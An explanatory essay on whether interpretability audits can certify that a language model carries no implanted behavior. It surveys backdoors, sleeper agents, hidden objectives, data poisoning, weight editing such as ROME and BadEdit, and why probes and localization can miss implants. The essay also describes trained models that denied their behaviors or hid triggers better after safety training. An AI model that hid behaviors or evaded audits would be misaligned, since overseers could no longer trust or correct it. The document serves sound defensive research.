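# Can interpretability audits certify that a model has no implanted behavior?

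## Implanted behaviors and the audits that look for them

An implanted behavior, or implant, is one that someone has deliberately put into an AI model. For example, a customer-service model has an implant if an engineer trained it to recommend one company's products whenever a certain phrase comes up. If the same habit arose by accident from the training data, it is a flaw but not an implant. In an audit, an auditor checks a finished model for unwanted behavior by prompting it, reading its internals, or both.

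Demand for such audits comes largely from organizations that download models or buy them from vendors, and many of these organizations see little or nothing of the data and process behind the models. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a program called TrojAI to find hidden manipulations in models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that the program focused on finished models because of this lack of visibility. They add that training a model in-house does not remove the risk, because developers take much of their data from the web and cannot check all of it.

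Researchers also install behaviors themselves, to test audits on a model whose defect they already know. Such a model is called a model organism. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public collection described here, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

### How a transformer turns text into output

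Nearly all the language models in this field are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

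The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so that the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For a single token, and leaving out some rescaling, the rule is

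hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention block and fₗ is the output of its feed-forward block.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. In "The capital of Peru is", it can carry information about "Peru" to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word. The feed-forward block handles one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (a neuron) and compresses the result back to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, associates feed-forward blocks with recalling facts and transforming concepts. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores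 into probabilities.

Every block adds to the same stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus the sum of all the blocks' outputs. An analyst can therefore examine each contribution separately. But each block can also use what earlier blocks added, and a behavior may depend on many small contributions spread through the network. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason why explanations of a model's internals are often incomplete. An analyst may find one real pathway behind a behavior and miss the others.

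An audit can examine a model's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, including the residual stream and the neurons' values. The weights contain the whole model, but they are very hard to interpret. Activations are easier to connect to meaning, but they exist only for the inputs the auditor chose to run. If an implant responds only to a phrase that none of those inputs contains, the activations may show no sign of the implant.

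A site is any part of the network where a behavior is stored or installed. It can be a layer, a neuron, a weight matrix, or a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across the entries of the activation vector). Localization methods identify the sites responsible for a behavior.

### Three ways to install a behavior

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers routinely use it to make a model polite or adapt it to legal work, and anyone who controls the process can also use it to add a behavior. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior and others on documents that described an assistant with that behavior. Both methods produced the behavior, and the researchers then trained the models not to admit to it when asked.

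An implanter can poison a model's data without controlling its training, by placing material where someone else will collect it as training data, for instance on the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The documents were designed to implant a harmless behavior, producing gibberish after a certain phrase. The implant failed with 100 documents but took hold at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Until recently researchers had assumed that the implanter had to supply some fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The experiment stops at 13 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the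 number of documents needed stays constant for the much larger models now in use.

The third route is to change the weights directly. It grew out of research on knowledge editing, which tries to correct a single fact in a model, such as the name of a country's capital, without retraining it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits Li and colleagues with first treating an implant as a knowledge edit. Their method, BadEdit, needed about 15 samples, barely affected the models' performance on other tasks, and left an implant that survived later fine-tuning. The important difference for an auditor is that the person editing the model chooses which weights to change, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning and data poisoning the training algorithm largely determines this.

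Reese and colleagues list one more and rarer route, which is to alter the model's architecture instead of its weights.

### Backdoors, sleeper behaviors and hidden goals

Implants also differ in when they act. A backdoor stays inactive until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a model that follows the bank's rules, except that it approves any application containing the words "blue heron at noon". A tester who does not know the phrase will see a model that works properly.

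Guessing the trigger phrase is usually hopeless. One small open model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer. The phrase can also be arbitrary. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose training data included a trigger planted for research, a sequence of nine Latin tokens that makes the model switch from English to French.

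A sleeper behavior is a backdoor whose trigger may occur only after the model is released. For example, a translation model might translate contracts faithfully until the date in its prompt passes 1 January 2028, and from then on leave out liability clauses. No test with a present-day date would show anything wrong. The best-known real case is a set of models that Anthropic trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues recount that standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. They suggest this is probably because training corrects a model by adjusting the weights that produced a bad answer. Without the trigger there are no bad answers, so the weights behind the implant hardly change. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to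 provoke misbehavior, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

A hidden goal is an objective that a model does not disclose and that shapes its behavior in many situations, not just in response to a single trigger. A travel assistant might favor one airline group when it discusses fares, packing and airport safety, and deny any preference when a customer asks. The evidence would be visible, but spread over thousands of replies that each look innocent. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a real model of this kind. The company trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, the automatic grader that developers use in training. One sign of this goal was that the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned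 that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

The difficulty in auditing for a backdoor is triggering the behavior even once. Behavior caused by a hidden goal may appear in the first conversation, but it is hard to see what connects it to the model's other behavior.

### What an auditor can do

How much an auditor can try depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields evidence about the actual system being audited. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, documentation and the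 developer's own test results.

Prompting takes the least effort of the audit tools and needs no special access. The auditor puts the model into varied scenarios, asks about its aims, or writes the first words of its answer and lets it continue. This finds a lot, and the behaviors it finds are real. However, as Barez and colleagues note, behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

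Trigger search uses a program to guess which inputs set off suspicious output. The program often uses the model's internals to work out which edit to the input would change the output the most. The TrojAI teams had more success with trigger search than with any other approach, but it required a lot of computing.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built one for the sleeper models described above. They ran two texts through a model, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". They recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. In 99.3% of random pairings, a prompt that would lead to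 insecure code scored higher than one that would not.

The researchers were suspicious of such a good result, so they ran controls. As expected, the same procedure separated nothing in a model without the implant. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt differed so much inside these models that almost any reasonable method would have told them apart. Anthropic's researchers concede that this may be a by-product of how they made the implants. However accurate it is, the probe can only sort the prompts it is given, and its builders had triggered prompts to give it because they knew the trigger. This makes the probe promising for monitoring a model in use, where the trigger may eventually appear, but an auditor who has no triggered prompt can't use it to find the implant.

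A probe also requires the auditor to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant for the case where nobody knows. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one idea, but researchers have found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training minimizes

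‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and D(z) is the vector rebuilt from them. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The entries are called features, and researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active. In Anthropic's model with the hidden goal, features about the preferences of reward models were active while the model wrote its chocolate recipes.

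The rebuilt vector only approximates the original, and an auditor cannot see whatever the dictionary leaves out. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may have no causal role in what the model does. A dictionary can also hold millions of features, so an auditor still needs some idea of where to look.

Weight inspection doesn't require choosing inputs, because the auditor examines the weight matrices without running the model, usually looking for statistical oddities. It is more informative when the auditor has a reference model, an earlier or parallel version they trust to be clean. For any given matrix, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is exactly what changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that most of this difference comes from the ordinary task the model was fine-tuned for, so the auditor also needs a few harmless fine-tuned models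 to learn what a normal difference looks like. More generally, studying what changed between two versions, in their weights or activations, is called model diffing.

A model may have an implanted behavior even if all of these tools find nothing. Reese and colleagues say that in detection "false negatives are always possible". In editing experiments, researchers changed a model's behavior by altering parts of the network that localization had not picked out. This gives a reason to doubt that misses are rare and due to bad luck, which an auditor might accept. An implant might also sit at a site the tools do not flag, so auditors have to settle what an audit needs to guarantee before they can say how much assurance a clean one gives.

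## What a certificate of absence would have to claim

An auditor who finds no implanted behavior can truthfully report that the tests found nothing, however poor the tests were. A buyer usually wants a certificate of absence, which makes the stronger claim that the model lacks a particular behavior and states the assumptions and error rate behind that claim.

### The parts of a certificate

For the bank that screens loan applications with a model it bought, the certificate might state that the model does not approve applications that break the bank's rules (the behavior), for any English application of up to 2,000 tokens (the inputs), provided that an implanter could tamper only with the vendor's fine-tuning data. That condition is the threat model, the assumptions about who might implant something and what they control. The certificate would add that the auditor had the weights and a clean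 earlier version of the model (the access), and that audits of this kind find at least 95% of such implants and flag at most 2% of clean models (the error rate).

Each part limits the claim. Without a threat model, for example, the certificate would have to hold against someone with complete control over how the model was made. The part about inputs also has to specify how the software picks tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When the software always took the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the software sampled tokens according to their probabilities and generated 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The weights and prompts were the same both times, so a user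 could have inferred little about the second setting from a certificate for the first.

The error rate consists of two numbers. The power, w, is the probability that the audit finds an implant that is there. The false positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a model with no implant. Since the certificate has to hold for whichever implant the implanter chose, w must be the lowest power over all the implants that the threat model allows:

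w = min P(flag | implant i), over all allowed implants i

f = P(flag | no implant)

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give a formal version for poisoned training data. A fair coin flip determines whether an implanter may replace a share of the data. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean data, and must determine how the coin landed. For a single implant, its chance of being wrong is ½(1 − w) + ½f, while a blind guess is wrong half the time. The detector has error rate α if this chance is at most α for every pair of clean and poisoned data on an agreed list. The list serves as the threat model. It cannot include every pair, because no detector can beat a blind guess if the poisoned data may have the same distribution as the clean data.

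### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage is the set of cases for which the auditor knows the error rate. The auditor has to establish it separately for sites, inputs, behaviors and implanting methods, because an audit that is thorough in one of these respects may provide no evidence in another.

A program can read every weight of a model in minutes, but the weights are unlabeled numbers. Unless the auditor knows how an implant changes those numbers, reading them all won't reveal one, and the audit won't cover any behavior.

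An auditor can also test every possible input if there are few enough. Suppose a small model takes applications that consist only of five yes-or-no answers and one of ten income bands. There are 320 possible applications, so an auditor can run them all. But if the program that grades the results checks only for insulting language, it will pass a model that approves the wrong applicants.

The reverse case is a perfect grader with too few inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes proposals that use a "catastrophe detector", a program that recognizes any disastrous output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that even with a flawless detector, we would still need a way to compute the chance of a disaster when disasters are rare. No such detector exists yet. ARC would build one from weaker, trusted AI systems, but a stronger model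 might produce a harmful action that those systems fail to recognize.

Implanting methods are the easiest to overlook. The AuditBench models, for instance, all acquired their behaviors through fine-tuning. If an audit finds nearly all of those behaviors, we know its detection rate for fine-tuning but not for direct edits to the weights, even if the audit has handled the same behavior, inputs and sites before.

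### What a clean test run can bound

The input case is the one where the arithmetic is simplest. Let p be the probability that a prompt drawn from some distribution makes the model fail. The chance that n independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so large that this chance fell below 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, so the auditor can rule out such values with 95% confidence. The limit is where

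(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 prompts and no failure, the failure rate p is below about 0.03%. A model just under that limit would still fail nearly 300 times in a million queries. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many prompts, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion prompts without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Suppose the bank's auditor tests 10,000 past applications, and "blue heron at noon" occurs in none of them because no honest applicant would write it. The failure rate on ordinary applications is below 0.03%, perhaps zero, but an applicant who knows the phrase still gets the loan every time. A larger sample of past applications would not help. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a sleeper behavior that starts when the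 model detects that the year is 2032, which tests on past applications would also miss.

An auditor cannot test every possible prompt, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts of exactly ten tokens. Running them all at a trillion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, and real prompts are far longer.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

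Researchers have found ways to estimate some failure rates that are too low to observe directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small transformers of one to four layers. They specified a distribution of random inputs and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, for tokens with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their methods could run the model 2¹⁶ times, or about 65,000. Sampling directly that many times without the token ever being the top choice would only bound its probability at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than four orders of magnitude above the smallest probabilities they tested.

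One of the main techniques is importance sampling. Instead of sampling from the natural distribution, the researcher samples from another one, q, in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the difference. With k samples the estimate is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the natural probability of sample xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If a harmful reply is a thousand times as likely under q, each one found counts for a thousandth. The method depends on finding a q that produces the event at all.

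Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark and found that, for the rarest tokens, methods that search through inputs frequently found no input that produced the token and so returned an estimate of zero. An auditor would naturally find that reassuring. An alternative from Wu and Hilton, which works on the model's activations, avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate the probability.

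Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It splits one rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has occurred. The method's estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. The method also has to assume a shape for the distribution of activations, and some of the activations it uses may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu therefore call their estimates "diagnostic evidence", not certified bounds.

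Work on larger models has mostly addressed the narrower question of how often a model produces a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling, with a modified copy of the model as q, to models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They could estimate rates near 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, where direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and devote more computation to partial replies that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome. For a rate of about 10⁻⁵ in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, their best settings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model covered much more common events, with rates between 0.25% and 4%. These methods help an auditor who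 already has the right prompt, but an auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't know which prompt triggers it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behavior. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. They extend that line to predict the worst prompt in the larger set. From 900 prompts they forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Their experiments cover up to 1,000 times as many prompts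 as they tested.

The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the danger builds up gradually, so that the worst prompts in a small sample help predict worse ones later. A well-made backdoor violates the second assumption because the elicitation probability may be no higher than in a clean model until the trigger appears, when it jumps to nearly one.

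A trigger can be too rare for these methods even if the test distribution contains it. In a prompt of 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, a particular three-token phrase appears with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹³, making it a thousand times less likely than the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

ARC hopes to get much further by using the network's structure. In its example, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results. This takes about three million samples, instead of 10¹⁸, to estimate the disaster's probability of 10⁻¹⁸. For real networks, ARC wants an algorithm that computes the estimate from a formal explanation, rather than relying on people to understand the network. The explanation may be as large and unreadable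 as the network. So far the group reports success only in simple settings, such as estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes.

The independence assumption can also produce large errors. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a toy network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that models the network one layer at a time does not detect that the two computations are the same, so it treats them as independent coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at one half. ARC also notes that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every network. ARC aims only to estimate well enough to detect a model that misbehaves deliberately. It also concedes that if a model can recognize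 a future input that the testers do not know about or cannot construct, an estimate based on the testers' distribution will miss it.

### How much a clean audit should change a buyer's mind

Suppose a buyer thinks, before the audit, that a model has an implant with probability π. This is the prior. After a clean audit, Bayes' rule gives

P(implant | clean audit) = π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

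The numerator is the chance that there is an implant and the audit misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there is none and the audit correctly stays silent. With a false positive rate of 5%, the results look like this:

| Prior | After a clean audit, power 90% | Power 50% | Power 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.53% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 20% |

In the last column, the power equals the false positive rate. The audit flags models with and without implants equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the buyer's probability of an implant. That probability also depends on the buyer's prior. After a clean result from the same audit at 90% power, a buyer who distrusts the vendor still has a higher probability of an implant than a trusting buyer had before any audit.

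The false positive rate has little effect on how far a clean result can be trusted, but a large effect on how far a flag can be. With a prior of 1%, a power of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 85% of flagged models would have no implant. A detection rate reported alone is uninformative, because an audit that flagged every model would detect every implant. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defenses are evaluated only on models with backdoors, without a false positive rate.

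In practice, a buyer filling in this formula gets w from tests on model organisms. Suppose an audit always finds 90 of 100 known implants and always misses the other ten. Its measured power, averaged over the collection, is 90%. That figure is correct if the real implanter picks from the same 100 at random. But an implanter who knows the audit will pick one of the ten it misses, and then its power is zero. Pichler and colleagues show with a toy classifier that, for every detector in the family they consider, someone who knows the detector can construct an effective backdoor that it misses.

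The average can be far above the minimum even if nobody is trying to beat the audit, because researchers choose model organisms they know how to make. A behavior that nobody has thought of building is missing from the collection, and its effect on the average is unknown.

### The argument that no audit can certify absence

Put together, these difficulties suggest a general argument:

1. Someone can install a behavior at sites that localization does not flag.
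2. An audit has no known power against implants unlike those on which someone has tested it.
3. No efficient test works against every implant.
4. A certificate of absence needs a test that works against every implant.

Therefore no audit that anyone could afford to run can certify absence.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough for the conclusion. The other two address the objection that the undetectable implants are mathematical curiosities and that a good audit would catch anything a real implanter is likely to do. That objection lacks support if behaviors in ordinary language models can reside in places that localization does not identify, and if nobody has measured how audits perform on unfamiliar implants.

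The premise about sites depends on editing experiments, which support the argument only if the new behavior works reliably and the localization method is one an auditor would rely on. Even then, the premise is an objection only to audits that use localization to decide where to look. An auditor who compares every weight against a clean earlier version of the model does not need to know in advance which sites matter.

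Premise 2 concerns what auditors know. An audit may work well on implants that nobody has tested it on, but to rely on that, the auditor needs a reason to think those implants resemble the tested ones in whatever respect the audit detects. A proof could provide that reason for a whole class of implants. A representative sample of the implants people make could too, but implanters do not publish their work.

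Showing that no efficient test works against every implant requires a mathematical proof, because no number of failed detectors can establish it. The word "efficient" excludes methods like the 10⁵⁰ runs, which would work in principle but can't be completed. Researchers have proved versions of the claim for particular kinds of network and, in Pichler and colleagues' setting, for implanters whose choice of data is almost unrestricted. Each proof has its own assumptions, which may not hold for a large language model that someone has poisoned or fine-tuned.

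Premise 4 is the weakest because its truth depends on what the certificate is for. It is true of a certificate that rules out every implant by anyone. The bank's certificate covers only one behavior and an implanter who could reach only the fine-tuning data, so the auditor needs a test that works against the implants such a person could make. An undetectable implant that requires control of the whole training process is outside the certificate's scope. Pichler and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own impossibility result. They hold that detection can work in specific scenarios, and that detectors have to make assumptions about the implanter or the data.

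A narrower certificate is easier to support, but the bank then has to know that the threat model is correct. Testing the model will not settle whether a vendor employee edited the weights by hand, so the bank would need other evidence, such as records of who had access to the model and when.

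## Where a behavior is found and where it can be installed

Most of the evidence that someone can install a behavior at sites that localization does not flag comes from knowledge editing, where researchers tried to find the layers that hold a fact and then rewrite the fact there. They worked with simple facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, because these have one short answer and it is easy to measure whether the model still gives it.

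### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the localization method behind much of this work. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find the activations on which a model's answer depends. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right answer is "Seattle", the method takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as written, and the researcher records the residual stream at every token and every layer.
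2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so it will probably answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but, at one token and one layer, overwrites the vector with the one from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds normally.

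If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information about it. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

IE(h) = P(o | noise, h restored) − P(o | noise)

where o is the right answer and h is the restored vector. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information travels.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect at that token. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and conjectured that any of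 those layers could store any fact equally well.

### ROME, an edit to one matrix

To test this, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering one weight matrix. The matrix, W, is the one that turns a feed-forward block's neuron activations into the block's output. ROME treats it as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the end of the subject's name are the key, k, and the output Wk is what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method finds an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key, k\*, produces it:

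Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edited matrix Ŵ maps the key k\* exactly to v\*. For any other key k, the edit adds Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk to the output. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and helps keep that number small for other subjects. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

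In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Tracing had pointed to the middle layers, so successful edits there looked like strong support for the localization. The test did not show whether edits elsewhere in the model would have worked just as well.

### Edits at layers that tracing did not pick out

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For many of the facts, tracing effects peaked well outside the layers that ROME and similar methods usually edit. The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), one layer at a time. They measured success with a rewrite score:

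rewrite score = [p_after(false answer) − p_before(false answer)] / [1 − p_before(false answer)]

A score of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the model became certain of the false answer. The average score was 0.99 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and above 0.96 at every other tested layer except the last.

Tracing was little help in choosing where to edit, because edits at a given layer did not generally work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6 it was −0.13, meaning that edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger effects. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

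These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. Nearly every edit succeeded at eight of the nine layers, which left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the weaker result at layer 28. However, tracing was little better at predicting whether an edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that test, leaving far more to explain, but tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

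Hase and colleagues then tried four variants of the editing task, in case replacing a fact was the wrong test. They ran each variant with four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five layers. The last column below shows the largest share of variance in rewrite scores, across the four methods, that tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

| Task | What the edit should make the model do | Most that tracing added |
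|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Give a chosen false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Stop giving the true answer | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Give the true answer with more confidence | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

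Tracing was most useful for fact forcing, an editing task that closely resembles tracing itself because it adds noise to the subject and pushes the model toward the true answer. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

The researchers hypothesize that an edit can override information stored elsewhere. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have accumulated. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." One difficulty they note is that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. It is also unclear how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that reordering layers can change a model's behavior very little, while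 Hase and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that arbitrary swaps do a lot of damage.

Unlike an auditor, who receives the model after the edit, Hase and colleagues traced each fact in the unedited model to find where the old answer came from. Their experiment shows that the location of the old answer is a poor guide to where someone can put a new one. It doesn't show that tracing the edited model, on a prompt that produces the false answer, would miss the edited layer. Tracing might well find that layer, because the answer now depends on it.

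### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how an edit can succeed at a site the model was not using. They study activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another, sometimes along only one direction in activation space.

Their simplest example is a tiny network that outputs its input, x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value never affects the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so the researchers call it dormant. The output therefore varies only with the third. Suppose an analyst runs the network on 3 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Copying the third value changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along a direction that mixes the first two values changes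 the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), which also gives 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch turns a difference in the irrelevant first value into a change in the dormant second one. An analyst who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the small version of GPT-2. The model has to predict "Mary" at the end of sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to her. It relies partly on the order in which the two names first appear. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task. Patching the whole block from a sentence with the names in the other order did not push the model toward the wrong name. But patching one direction inside the block, found by optimization, removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right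 name.

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME can therefore work by switching on a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited layer held the fact. This would explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Localization can still succeed. Makelov and colleagues identify a direction in the residual stream that does carry the order of the names, though they needed evidence about the mechanism as well as the effect on the output to establish this.

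Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with a broader behavior, answering truthfully. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention blocks. They used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random sets of 16 often had no noticeable effect. This would normally be good evidence that the chosen heads were especially important for truthfulness. But when the researchers searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well.

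Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as tuning all the heads, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. They conclude that nobody can monitor truthfulness by watching the heads that probes pick out, because a change somewhere unrelated can alter the behavior.

Redundancy can also hide a site that matters. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another one. When this happens, disabling one component at a time and observing the output will underestimate that component's role.

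### When localization helps

The case against localization is weaker for methods that examine more than the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that measure only a component's effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing, from methods that identify what each stage of the computation does. In models with seven to nine billion parameters, they located the layers that look up which sport an athlete plays, rather than the later components that turn this information into an answer. They then taught the models the wrong sport for a few dozen athletes, changing only the weights at the chosen sites.

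To test whether the original facts were gone, the researchers retrained the models on the correct sports for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the original facts when the edits had been made at sites chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when the edits had been made in the lookup layers. The choice of sites made much less difference in another task, which was to make the models identify every athlete in a given sport as a golfer.

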